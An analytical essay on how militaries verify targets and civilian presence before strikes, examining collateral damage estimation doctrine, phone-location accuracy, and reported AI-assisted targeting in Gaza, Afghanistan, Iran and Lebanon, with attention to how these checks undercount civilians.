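# Checking for civilians before a strike: a fresh look at the site or a repeat of the signal that chose it

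## What must a last check before a strike establish?

Hours or years can pass between the intelligence that puts a place on a target list and the strike. In that time, the person being targeted may leave, other people may move in, and a building's use may change. A last check is any verification between a commander's approval of the target and the release of the weapon. It can be as thorough as a drone watching a roof for a day, or as limited as a second query to the database that produced the target.

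Suppose intelligence officers believe that a phone belongs to a member of an armed group. At eleven at night, a tracking system places the phone at his family's house, and an officer has to decide whether to bomb the house. Her decision rests on three claims. The first is that the man is a lawful target, meaning that the law of war allows an attacker to kill him. (If the target were a building, the claim would be that it is a military objective.) The second, target presence, is that he is in the house now. The third, civilian absence, is that no civilians are where the bomb would kill or injure them.

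The claim that no civilians are present is often false, and a strike can be lawful even when it is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01B, 2015), the US rulebook on the subject, gives the legal limit as civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage the attacker expects. But an officer cannot weigh harm to people she does not know about, so the claim needs checking even where a strike would be lawful with civilians present.

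The check must establish that the man belongs to the group, that he is at the site, and that no civilians are there. Each claim needs different evidence, and the phone provides very little of it. Its location doesn't show whether he belongs to the group, though it helps show that he is at the site if he is the one carrying it. If he has just come home at night, the location suggests that civilians are present, because he has probably come home to his family.

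Absence is also harder to show than presence. One clear sighting of the man establishes that he is there, but not seeing a child is evidence that none is there only to the extent that a child in the house would have been visible. The search area extends beyond the house to every neighbouring room that the blast or fragments can reach.

### From signal to release

The source signal is the data a military uses to generate a target, such as a phone's movements or an entry in a target database. Staff then have to nominate the target, approve it, find it at a given moment, estimate the harm to civilians and choose a munition before a weapon is released. Software now does part of the work at most of these steps.

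Much of the public detail about Gaza comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the outlet Local Call that relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify their accounts. As the officers described it, a program called Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Those who scored above a threshold became potential targets. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each low-ranking man, enough to confirm from the voice that the target was male. A second system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked people and alerted the army when they entered their family homes. Collateral damage was examined before the bombing. The Conversation described the two systems together as automating the find, fix, track and target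 steps of the military "kill chain".

The Israeli military rejects this account. Its spokesperson told +972 that such programs are only "auxiliary tools" and that an analyst must independently examine every target. Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the military uses a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, but could not confirm any other technical details or document how far the military combined its digital tools with other intelligence.

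According to the officers, the 20-second voice check came before approval, so it was not a last check. The only check they describe of whether the target was present is the alert that he had come home. Human Rights Watch understands that this alert came from phone tracking.

In an American case, the target came from a database entry instead of a phone. On 28 February 2026, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people. In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, unnamed officials described how the site became a target. The entry still classed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff fed the entry into Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines more than 150 data inputs for commanders, and the site appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Much of the work of preparing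 target lists took minutes instead of hours. The officials said some personnel expected Maven to flag outdated information. A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. The Pentagon said its investigation was still open and declined to comment further.

Whether software should join these steps is disputed. The war crimes researcher Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?*, objected to an Israeli tool called Fire Factory, which two Israeli academics had described as merging target development with the analysis of weapons. Elliott wants a firewall between the two, so that the people who choose munitions do not also decide whom to hit. Cox, a former US military lawyer, replied beneath the article that intelligence and operations staff work side by side for good reason,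 and that separating them would put civilians at more risk. For a last check, the data probably matter more than how the teams are organised, because two teams that read the same database entry will share any mistake in it, while one team with both a phone reading and a camera might catch it.

### Recent, independent, relevant

A fresh look is a new visual observation of the site, made for this strike by drone, aircraft, satellite or a camera on the ground. A repeat check queries the source that produced the target again, such as the same phone or entry. The newer check is not necessarily the better one, because three properties matter. These are how recent the check is, whether it is independent, meaning that its errors do not share a cause with the errors of the source signal, and whether it bears on the claim in question.

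If a target gave his phone to his brother on Tuesday, a new reading on Thursday night will be wrong about who is in the house, even if it is only a minute old, for the same reason as every reading since Tuesday. An officer told +972 Magazine that this was a common error: a target passed his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", and the army bombed that person at home. Checking for a male voice would catch the error if his wife had the phone, but not if his brother did. Even when the target is carrying the phone, a new reading doesn't show who else is in the building.

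The Minab site shows the reverse. According to the Los Angeles Times, a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The image was more than seven years old by the day of the strike, so it could not have shown who was in the building that Saturday. But it came from a camera rather than the database entry, and it bore directly on the false claim that the site was military, so it was a better check of that claim than any number of new queries to the entry.

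Live video can also fail on relevance. A feed of an empty courtyard is recent and independent, and it is good evidence that no one is in the courtyard, but it is much weaker evidence that no one is in the bedrooms.

The person doing the check can also make it less independent. Human Rights Watch points to automation bias, the habit of trusting a digital tool's output even when other information contradicts it. An analyst who already believes the house holds a fighter may see an ambiguous figure on the screen as a fighter.

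US doctrine requires something like a last check on the target. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, staff must establish positive identification during target development and again before engagement, or the process stops. The reason, given in a footnote, is that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target, according to operational feedback. Accepted methods range from visual recognition to electronic systems and biometric devices. The definition does not require the second identification to use a different source from the first, so a repeat of the first check could satisfy it, although combatant commands set their own procedures and may require more.

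### The collateral damage estimate

The step that deals with civilians is the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian harm a strike will cause. In the American method it has up to five levels. At each of the first four, the analyst draws a hazard area around the target, with a radius that depends on the weapon and how the crew will use it. If nothing civilian lies inside, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. If something does, the analyst moves up a level and tries tighter restrictions, such as using only guided weapons or delaying the fuse so that the bomb bursts below ground or inside the target.

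Only the fifth level puts a number on the people. For each affected building the formula is:

casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The density comes from a table for the country or region, with separate values for day, night and special events, and for each type of building. The casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25, depending on the weapon and how close the building is.

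Suppose the house next door has two floors, each 30 feet by 25, for a total of 1,500 square feet, and the weapon's effects reach half of it. If the table gives eight people per 1,000 square feet at night, a casualty factor of 1.0 gives an estimate of 0.75 × 8 × 1.0, or six casualties. The lower factor of 0.25 gives 1.5, which the analyst rounds up to two when adding it to the total. The analyst then compares the total with a cut-off in the rules of engagement. If the night figure exceeds the cut-off and the day figure does not, the target may carry the restriction "day attack only".

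The standard calculation forecasts how many people are in a house from what houses of that kind usually hold. If the forecast is six, it stays six whether the neighbours are away at a wedding or have three displaced families asleep on their floor, because the calculation doesn't require anyone to look. A good observation describes who is in that particular house that night.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders not to treat the table values as "ground truth", describe the estimates as perishable, and warn analysts never to present the result as a precise casualty count. Analysts may replace the table values with current intelligence on who comes and goes, known as pattern of life. This fresh look can improve the estimate, but the refined figure holds only as long as someone keeps the intelligence up to date.

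The instruction explicitly excludes "unknown transient civilian or noncombatant personnel" from the estimate, meaning people in passing cars, people walking down the street, and anyone else whose presence the analyst cannot predict with reasonable certainty. The Joint Chiefs advise studying the pattern of life to find gatherings of civilians, and timing the strike to avoid them when possible. If human shields are known to be at the target but it is unclear whether they are there willingly, analysts must count them as protected, so doubt about a known person's status raises the estimate.

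The imagery used for the estimate can also be old. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an earlier edition, set an age limit of 90 days for imagery, or 180 if nothing suggested a change in the area. The 2015 text requires an analyst who has no imagery less than 90 days old to present the added risk to the commander. Imagery that is 90 days old is reasonable for mapping buildings but no use for finding out who is at home.

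Cox, in his reply to Elliott, says that US forces need a full formal estimate only for deliberate targets, and need no estimate at all when they are defending troops. For fleeting targets, a forward observer or aircrew makes a spoken "field" estimate, which the Joint Chiefs call a degraded mode. A high estimate sends the decision up the chain of command but does not by itself forbid a strike. The French armed forces' doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), also presents its method as an aid to decisions, not a restriction on them. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* says that US procedures of this kind come mainly from counter-insurgency, and that many would be unworkable against an enemy of similar strength.

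The table sets the usual checks, and the estimate that often stands in for one, against the three claims.

| Check | Lawful target | Target presence | Civilian absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reading of the same phone (repeat check) | Adds nothing | Locates the phone; repeats any mistake about who carries it | Adds nothing; at a family home at night, civilians are likely |
| Second query of the target database (repeat check) | Repeats the entry, with its errors | Repeats the recorded location | Adds nothing |
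| Satellite image several years old | Can expose a civilian use that the entry missed | Useful for buildings, not for people | Adds nothing about the day of the strike |
| Live drone video (fresh look) | Can show signs of civilian or military use | Strong if the camera catches the person, weak if he stays indoors | Shows people in the open; can miss those inside |
| Collateral damage estimate (forecast) | Takes it as given | Takes it as given | Predicts a number; does not observe anyone |

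## What does a phone's location reveal about who is in a house?

A phone's location is an estimate that can be wrong by a few metres or by several kilometres, depending on the method used. The three common methods are comparing the phone's signal at several cell towers, reading a satellite position from the handset, and checking which Wi-Fi routers the handset can detect. All three locate only the phone, so an officer has to infer who is in the house, and that inference can be wrong even when the location is exact.

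### Three ways to locate a phone

A phone that is switched on stays in contact with nearby cell towers so that the network can route calls to it. The roughest estimate of its location is the area served by the tower it is using, which may be a few streets in a city or several kilometres across in the countryside. Comparing when its signal reaches three or more towers gives a more precise position. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a difference in arrival times shows how much closer the phone is to one tower than to another. This method uses only the phone's ordinary signal. In dense streets, though, signals bounce off walls, and a delay of a tenth of a millionth of a second adds 30 metres to the apparent distance.

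With satellite positioning, a phone works out its own position from the timing of signals from at least four satellites. It sends nothing back to the satellites, so anyone else who wants the position has to get it from the handset, through an app, the phone company or spyware. Under an open sky, the position is usually accurate to within several metres. Indoors, roofs and walls weaken the signals, so the phone may get an inaccurate position or none.

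Wi-Fi fills part of that gap. Every router broadcasts an identifier, and technology companies keep databases of where each router is, so a phone that detects three known routers must be near all of them. This works indoors, and best in dense housing, where there are many routers. But the routers must have electricity and still be where the database lists them, and neither is a safe assumption in a bombed city.

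### From metres to houses and floors

Some of the best public figures on location accuracy come from the rules for emergency calls, because dispatchers often have to find callers inside buildings. In the United States, the telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), sets the standards, and ABI Research, a technology consultancy, gives the horizontal standard as within 50 metres for 80 per cent of calls. 3GPP, which writes the technical standards for mobile networks, concluded from a study that existing methods could meet that standard, but that indoor positioning needed new ones, including Wi-Fi.

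A circle with a radius of 50 metres covers about 7,850 square metres. If each house in a crowded neighbourhood measures 30 feet by 25, or about 70 square metres, and houses cover half the ground, the circle holds about 56 houses. A system can meet the standard even if one phone in five is outside the circle. If the error shrinks to 20 metres, the circle holds about nine houses. At five metres it is about the size of one house, which is enough to pick out a farmhouse in a field but not always enough to tell a terraced house from the one next door.

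In a block of flats, a phone's horizontal position doesn't show which floor it is on. Urgent Communications' *FCC adopts new rules for Z-axis vertical location of wireless 911 callers* reports that Ajit Pai, then the FCC's chairman, said responders might know a caller's address and still find it difficult or impossible to work out the floor. The FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* therefore required in 2019 that height be accurate to within three metres, up or down, for 80 per cent of indoor emergency calls from phones capable of providing it.

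RCR Wireless' *What is Z-axis location information for wireless 911 calls?* reported trials of two companies' systems for estimating a phone's height. In 80 per cent of test calls, NextNav's system was accurate to within 1.8 metres and Polaris's to within 4.8. If each storey is three metres high, an error of up to 1.8 metres leaves one or two possible floors, the FCC's three metres leaves two or three, and 4.8 metres leaves three or four. In each case, a fifth of calls can have larger errors.

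The systems relied on the phone's air pressure sensor, which varies from one handset to another. Pressure falls by about 12 pascals for every metre of height, so a sensor that reads 36 pascals too low puts the caller one floor too high. According to RCR Wireless' *FCC proposes three-meter vertical accuracy for 80% of indoor 911 calls*, the test report called continuous calibration of each device "essential".

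These figures are for cases where the phone and the network both help to find the phone's location. A military may do better, for example with a receiver on an aircraft, but militaries rarely publish their accuracy. It may also do worse, because war damages the network. Human Rights Watch points out that Israel cut the power lines to Gaza, the fuel blockade helped shut down the only power station, and bombing did massive damage to the telephone infrastructure. It expects this damage and loss of power to make locations from cell towers less accurate.

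Human Rights Watch concluded in 2024 that phone location data is not accurate enough to establish that a specific person is in a place at a specific time. Its first reason was that neither cell tower data nor satellite positioning is accurate enough on its own to locate a phone for a precision attack. It gave no error in metres for either. The claim about satellite positioning seems reasonable for a phone in a block of flats but too strong for one in the yard of an isolated house. Its second reason was that a phone is not a reliable stand-in for a person, a problem that better positioning would not fix.

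### From the phone to the people inside

In the earlier example, a tracking system places a man's phone at his family's house at eleven at night. To conclude that he is there, the officer has to assume that the signal comes from the phone he uses, that he has it with him, and that it is in this house and not the one next door. To say anything about civilians, she also has to know who else is there.

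A network recognises a phone by two numbers, one on the SIM card and one built into the handset. If the owner moves the SIM card to another handset, a tracker following the card goes with it, while one following the handset stays with the old device. If he puts a new SIM card in the same handset, only the tracker following the handset still follows the phone he is using. Human Rights Watch notes that people in conflict zones may change numbers or devices suddenly as their access to networks changes. In a 2021 book on military uses of AI, the head of Israel's signals intelligence unit listed repeated changes of phone among the traits that could raise suspicion of a person.

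Even if the military is tracking the right phone, the target may not have it with him. He may have lent it to a brother, sold it, or left it at home. For a strike on a home, a phone left behind is the worst case, because it is in the right house at an hour when he could plausibly be there, but only his family is inside. These errors may be most common among the people a military most wants to find, since a fighter who suspects that his phone is being tracked has a reason to leave it at home or give it away.

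Some invented numbers show how the doubts combine. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the signal comes from the phone the target uses, a 90 per cent chance that, if so, he has it with him, and an 80 per cent chance that the position picks out the right house. The chance that all three hold, putting him in the house, is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 68 per cent. A perfect position would raise that only to about 86 per cent, because it would not show the officer who is carrying the phone.

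To find out who else is in the house, an analyst could look for other phones at the same address, but many people don't have one. Before October 2023, Gaza's telecommunications ministry counted 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions for a population of more than two million. That is about one for every two people, and the share of people with a phone was lower if some had two numbers. Most young children don't have phones. If a household of two parents and six children has two phones and one is out of charge, an analyst searching for signals would find one phone for eight people.

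Missing phone signals make a house look emptier than it is. When the power goes out and phone batteries run down, a full house looks the same as an empty one in the network's data. Human Rights Watch warned that tools that use cell tower data to estimate civilian presence could lead commanders to conclude wrongly that few or no civilians were in an area.

### The Takhar strike

The best-documented dispute over whose phone a military was tracking concerns a US air strike in northern Afghanistan. On 2 September 2010, the strike hit a car in a six-vehicle convoy in Takhar province. Most accounts give ten dead, although Frontline's *A "Kill/Capture" Mission Challenged* (2011) gives eight. The US military said it had killed Muhammad Amin, the deputy "shadow governor" of Takhar in the Taliban's parallel administration. In *The Takhar attack*, a report for the Kabul research organisation Afghanistan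 Analysts Network, Clark (2011) concluded that it had killed a different man, Zabet Amanullah, who was campaigning in a parliamentary election.

Clark interviewed survivors, witnesses, police, Afghan officials and senior officers of the Special Forces unit that carried out the strike. *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence*, a blog post by emptywheel, quotes passages of her report that explain how the unit chose its target. The unit began with information from a detainee in US custody, which led it to his relative, Muhammad Amin. Analysts then monitored phones to map a network of insurgents around Amin. One of the numbers he called was in Kabul. The analysts came to believe that the SIM card for that number had passed to Amin, and that he had started to call himself Zabet Amanullah.

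According to Clark, Amanullah was a real person, the phone was his, and the SIM card never changed hands. He had been a Taliban commander but laid down his arms in 2001. The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'* reported that he lived openly in Kabul, studied English and computing, and had a stake in a pharmacy. Stamps in his passport put him in India for medical treatment at a time when intelligence officers believed their target was running operations in northern Afghanistan. In 2010 he went to Takhar to work on his nephew's campaign, and the trackers followed his phone there.

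The military rejected this. Ten days after the strike, ISAF Joint Command's *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete* (2010) reported the findings of a team from the NATO-led force and two Afghan ministries. The team was "very confident" that the target was in the car and died, but could not rule out civilian casualties. The team said other passengers were carrying weapons, and that video from the aircraft showed no campaign material on the outside of the car. Its leader called the strike "selective, surgical and legitimate".

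After Clark's report came out, a NATO spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel John Dorrian, told NPR's *Afghan Raids Common, But What If Target Is Wrong?* (2011) that Muhammad Amin and Zabet Amanullah were the same man. He said that the military had tracked him for nearly six months, that multiple sources had confirmed the strike hit the right person, and that intelligence gathered afterward had confirmed the Taliban commander's death. The military said it had iron-clad proof but could not publish it without exposing sensitive methods.

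Michael Semple, a Taliban specialist then at Harvard, said he found Muhammad Amin alive in Pakistan in early 2011 and interviewed him. The man carried identification in that name and matched, in Semple's words, "all the personal details that the Americans had on him". Replying to the military's rebuttal, the Afghanistan Analysts Network said it had checked the biography the Special Forces gave Clark against Amin's own account and two other independent sources (quoted in Foust, 2011, *Pretty Unreal*). Amin also said he and Amanullah had spoken by phone two days before the strike, which would be impossible if they were one person. This is weaker evidence than his being alive, because it rests on the word of an insurgent with an interest in embarrassing the Americans.

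The published evidence strongly favours Clark. Her case rests on a living man whom several sources identified and a dead man whose public life was well known, but outsiders cannot examine the military's evidence. The phone records were probably genuine. The governor of Takhar told NPR that Amanullah was not an insurgent but had kept in contact with some Taliban fighters, which could explain why his number appeared among Amin's calls. If so, the mistake was in identifying the phone's owner. When Clark pressed the officers about the existence of a real Zabet Amanullah, they said they were targeting telephones, not tracking a name.

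That also makes the six months of tracking less reassuring than Dorrian suggested, because new readings from the same SIM card would have repeated any mistake about who held it. The video didn't establish who was in the car either. It could show the car and perhaps armed passengers, but armed men might have been escorting a politician through rural Afghanistan as easily as an insurgent.

Asking someone in Takhar might have shown that the two men were different people. Clark told NPR that any local official could have said so, and The Independent noted that television coverage of the election would have helped too. The officers had a reason not to rely on local informants. They said, in another passage that emptywheel's readers quoted from the report, that they had learned to be wary of false allegations and tip-offs. Amanullah had a powerful local rival, and many Afghans assumed that someone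 had fed the Americans malicious information about him. The officers denied receiving any and said they had never heard of the rival. A tip from an enemy of the target would be poor evidence for a strike, but Amanullah's biography was public knowledge, and the officers could have checked it without trusting any single informant.

The phone revealed even less about the other people in the car. Clark found that all nine were civilians working on the campaign, and she asked whether the military was treating closeness to a target as enough to make a presumed civilian a combatant. She also credited the unit with choosing a place where it would not hit bystanders and striking only Amanullah's car. Those precautions limited the number of people hit but did not establish who was in the car.

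An arrest gives soldiers a chance to catch such a mistake, because they can look at a man's papers and ask his neighbours who he is. General David Petraeus, who then commanded the NATO-led force, said in an interview (Bailey, 2011, *General David Petraeus*) that "way over half" of one elite US unit's operations detained or killed the person they were after, with very few civilian casualties. He also said that his forces normally preferred to detain people. In Takhar, the military could not even send a ground force to assess the results straight after the strike, according to its first statement, reproduced in the Dutch blog post *Reconstructie aanval in Takhar met burgerdoden van 2 September 2010* (2011).

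### Beirut: precise location, people nearby

A military can locate a person very precisely when it combines several sources. New Lines' *Israel Called Its Beirut Strikes Precise. We Reconstructed Five of Them* used photographs, video, satellite imagery and interviews to examine Israeli strikes in and around the city in March and April 2026. On 23 March a missile hit an apartment in Mar Takla, a residential area southeast of Beirut, and killed Muhammad Ali Kourani, who had been inside for about an hour. Israel said he belonged to the Quds Force, the foreign operations branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The missile tore apart the room he was in but left rooms a few yards away largely intact. His wife and children survived.

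Israel said only that the strike relied on intelligence from the Shin Bet, its domestic security agency. Wes Bryant, a former US Air Force targeting specialist who later assessed civilian harm for the Pentagon, told New Lines that the operation probably combined cellphone geolocation with human intelligence. He thought Israeli forces had probably identified the side of the building and the apartment, and possibly the room. He inferred this from the damage and from how such operations usually work, and Israel has not confirmed it.

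The inference is plausible because it would be hard to pick out one room from a phone reading alone, whereas an informant who knew the apartment could give its floor and layout, and might see the man arrive. The informant would also be a source independent of the phone, so the two together would be much stronger evidence that the target was there than a phone signal at a family address.

But the man's wife and children were at home, a few yards away, when the missile hit. The apartment was in his wife's name. Bryant called the family's survival "pure luck" and believed that whoever approved the strike had accepted the risk to them. If he is right, a precise location made it possible to kill one man in one room, but the strike still endangered the civilians in the apartment.

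Thirteen days later, two small guided bombs went through the roof and fourth floor of a residential building in Ain Saadeh, a town east of Beirut, and exploded in a third-floor apartment. They killed Pierre Moawad, a local official of a Christian political party, his wife Flavia, and a neighbour, Roula Mattar. The intended target reportedly survived. An Israeli spokesman said Moawad "was definitely not a target", and the military said it was reviewing reports of harm to uninvolved people.

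New Lines could not establish what went wrong. Israel may have identified the wrong person or wrongly placed the right one in the building, or the bombs may have exploded a floor away from where the planners intended. Relatives of the dead suggested that someone linked to Hezbollah had rented the apartment above the Moawads', but the Lebanese army found no evidence of new tenants there. No public evidence shows that Israel was tracking a phone. If it was, a vertical error of three metres, which the American standard for emergency calls allows, would have been enough to confuse the two apartments.

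In another strike, on 18 March in central Beirut, munitions tore through three floors of a block of flats and killed Jad Kobeissi, a 15-year-old asleep in his room. Bryant suggested that the military may have known only which floor or section of the building its target was in. This too is his inference. Israel has not named a target or said which floor it was aiming at.

The deaths in Ain Saadeh also show why a list of residents is not enough. Mattar lived elsewhere in the building and had come upstairs for coffee. An accurate list of who lived in the Moawads' apartment would have missed her, and a phone's horizontal position would have been the same on either floor.

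## What was checked before strikes on homes in Gaza?

In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence staff who planned to bomb a home in Gaza tried to find out how many people were in it. Officers told +972 Magazine that staff spent a lot of time on this, watched the house to see who was living there, and recorded in a "target file" how many civilians were likely to die. After a strike, staff listened to the phone calls of bereaved relatives to learn whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him.

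The military used to approve attacks at home only on senior commanders. There were only a few dozen of them, so officers could check each one individually. An officer had to cross-check the evidence of the commander's rank, find out where he lived and establish in real time when he was there. In December 2024, The Washington Post described similar rules for the "target bank", the military's standing list of sites and people. Analysts had to confirm their findings with at least two independent sources and keep them up to date, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate each target.

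After Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the military extended the list to members of Hamas's armed wing of any rank. According to +972's sources, it then largely replaced the old count with software. Their accounts mostly concern low-ranking men in the first weeks of the war. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge such claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

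### From a name to an address

The reported sequence began with the scoring program Lavender, which marked about 37,000 people at its peak. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets, officers lowered the threshold and attacked people with lower scores.

About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and judged that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind it. The people wrongly listed included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of fighters, men who shared a fighter's name and nickname, and people using a phone that a fighter had once owned. On slow days, a lower threshold let in weaker matches, so the error rate was probably above 10 per cent.

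Some checks took longer than the 20-second voice check described earlier. People familiar with the work told the Washington Post that vetting a recommended target took from three minutes to five hours. They said the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to back a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained staff in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another person thought that halving the work was acceptable in wartime, and that the problem was that "they sometimes cut all the work".

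The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that it has no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. It described the supposed system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. But in a public presentation in February 2023, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which is closer to the journalists' account. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or another built on the same technology. The officer also said that people make the final decisions, which fits the military's account.

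Surveillance systems could then link each name to a house automatically, because almost everyone in Gaza had a family home on record. Officers waited for alerts from "Where's Daddy?" and similar programs, which tracked thousands of people at once. One source told +972 Magazine that he had added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Another said the military preferred to strike the men at home because that was much easier than finding them at military sites.

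The military sometimes struck at senior commanders with a much vaguer idea of where they were. An officer recalled it taking down four buildings when it knew that the target was in one of them. Another source said that on 17 October 2023 it authorised the killing of about 300 civilians to reach Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander in Bureij refugee camp, after locating him only imprecisely. A resident said the strikes destroyed 16 to 18 houses and that people pulled about 50 bodies from the rubble on the first day. In such cases the military had not confirmed exactly where the target was, so it hit every place he might be, which multiplied the number of civilians it needed to know about.

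### The limit on civilian deaths

Before striking a house, officers compared the estimated number of civilian deaths with a fixed limit. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024) summarised a December 2024 New York Times investigation, which found that an order issued immediately after 7 October let mid-ranking officers strike targets where up to 20 civilians risked death. The news site Nukta reported that the Times had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who helped select targets.

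+972 Magazine's sources gave limits of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a strike on a low-ranking man. One officer said the limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again. He also said officers "didn't really count people" in that first week because they couldn't tell whether people were at home.

With a limit of five, the estimate could decide whether a strike went ahead. The same officer complained that if the whole family was home, "we couldn't bomb it". So an estimate that was too low could allow a strike that an accurate count would have stopped.

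The choice of bomb made the count more important, because a bomb that flattens a house endangers everyone inside, however well it is aimed. Three sources said that the military used only unguided bombs on the low-ranking men Lavender had marked, to save expensive munitions, and that these bombs brought the whole house down on its occupants. They said the military would not strike such a man in a high-rise, because that would take a more expensive bomb that can destroy a single floor. The IDF replied that unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries, that onboard systems calculate the release point precisely, and that the clear majority of its munitions are guided.

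### The sector model

The estimate of who was in the house drew on a system that the military built to track the evacuation of northern Gaza. In October 2023, journalists visited a command centre in Beersheba where screens showed Gaza divided into 620 sectors, each coloured by how many of its residents had left. Human Rights Watch says the system combines cell tower locations with other surveillance data. According to reports at the time, it tracked over one million phones. Brigadier General Udi Ben Muha told the New York Times that the system was not "100 percent perfect" but gave officers the information they needed to make a decision.

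Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so an average sector held about 3,700. To get from a sector to a house, the military reportedly assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate as the neighbourhood around it:

people in the house = prewar residents × (phone use in the sector now ÷ phone use there before the war)

In +972 Magazine's example, the software counts five people in a house that had ten residents before the war, because half the people in the neighbourhood have left. The prewar figure came from the size of the building and its list of residents. The results were not always whole numbers. The sources said that, to save time, the military did not watch the houses to check the estimates. One source said the model "was not connected to reality" and that the military once bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

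A soldier gave the Washington Post a similar account of a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. His unit had orders to count the people in a district by the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower, then divide that count by the estimated number of residents. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision. Because the figure covered the whole district, every building in it would get the same light, however many people were inside.

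The soldier objected that the count missed children and any phone that was off or out of power. Missing children matters little if analysts compare phones now with phones before the war, as in the formula above, because children without phones are absent from both counts. If they compare phones with residents, a full district looks half empty, because Gaza had only about 0.45 mobile subscriptions per person. A reading of 25 per cent would then mean that about 55 per cent of the people were still there. Analysts may have scaled the phone count up to correct for this, though the soldier described the formula as simple. Dead batteries make the result too low under either method.

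The baseline may have been out of date too. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of the military's evacuation website, apparently posted by mistake. The data gave population figures, civilian movements, the number of attacks and the surnames of the largest extended families for each of the 620 blocks. The population figures were consistent with a ten-year-old census. A couple recorded in such a census might have four children by 2023. Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from or how the military used it, but the data resembled what journalists had described, and its troop positions matched those of mid-November 2023.

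Even with perfect phone counts and an up-to-date census, the assumption that houses empty evenly would cause errors. People who stay behind in a war tend to gather with relatives, or in buildings that still have a roof and water. Suppose a neighbourhood had 200 houses with 16 residents each, and 640 of those 3,200 people, or 20 per cent, remain. The model puts 3.2 people in every house. If the 640 have gathered in 40 of the houses, with 16 people in each, and the other 160 are empty, the model's estimate is wrong for every house even though its total for the neighbourhood is right.

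The alert from "Where's Daddy?" makes this worse, because it singles out a house where someone still lives. In the invented neighbourhood, a man who has just come home is almost certainly in one of the 40 occupied houses. The officer should then expect about 16 people, five times the model's figure. Officers who used the two together were relying on an estimate for an average house on a mostly deserted street, even though the alert indicated that this house was in use.

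### The Malaka house

The New York Times investigation described a strike on the Malaka family's house on 16 November 2023. Sixteen people had lived there before the war, but 52 were inside when the bomb fell. By the family's count, it killed at least 42 of them.

Nobody has published the officers' estimate for this house. If we assume, for illustration, that 20 per cent of the neighbours had remained, the model would have given 16 × 0.20, or about three people. That is below every limit the officers described, including the limit of five. The true number was about 16 times higher and would have exceeded all the limits they gave for low-ranking targets.

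A better phone count would not have corrected the estimate. Even if the system had shown that nobody had left the neighbourhood, the model would have given 16 people, less than a third of the real number, 52. The model would have reached 52 only if phone use in the sector had been more than three times its prewar level. A model of this kind can easily undercount the people in a house that has taken in displaced relatives, because it starts from the number who used to live there and, in a neighbourhood that people are leaving, can only lower that number.

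The case shows how wrong the model could be for a kind of household that was common in Gaza by then, when hundreds of thousands of people had left their homes and many had moved in with family. Without the military's own estimate, the case doesn't prove that the model caused these deaths. Officers may have used other intelligence, or accepted a higher number because of who the target was.

### Hours between the alert and the bomb

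The alert could also be out of date. Sources told +972 Magazine that a long time sometimes passed between the alert that a man had come home and the strike. One source understood that a target was home at 8 p.m., but the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then the man had moved to another house with his family. Two other families with children were in the bombed building.

The New York Times also reported a November 2023 strike that came about seven hours after the last check on the target. It killed two women, and the target survived. The other account has the same gap, but the published details don't show whether both describe the same strike.

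The gap may have come partly from how the military scheduled its attacks. An officer told +972 Magazine that the air force would come at 5 a.m. and bomb all the houses his team had marked. A man who set off an alert by coming home for dinner therefore had all night to leave, and a source said that targets did sometimes sleep elsewhere, for example underground. To illustrate with invented rates, if he had a 5 per cent chance of leaving in any given hour, the chance that he was still there seven hours later would be 0.95⁷, or about 70 per cent. At 10 per cent an hour, it would be about 48 per cent.

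A repeat check of the same phone shortly before the strike could have caught many of these departures, as long as the man took his phone with him. A source told +972 Magazine that officers sometimes double-checked the location and sometimes decided that a sighting in the last few hours was enough. The New York Times found that rechecks were required but that officers did not always make them. Three of +972's sources said they had witnessed a strike that hit a family's home without the target inside, because nobody had verified his location in real time. None of the published accounts gives the share of strikes that went ahead without a recheck.

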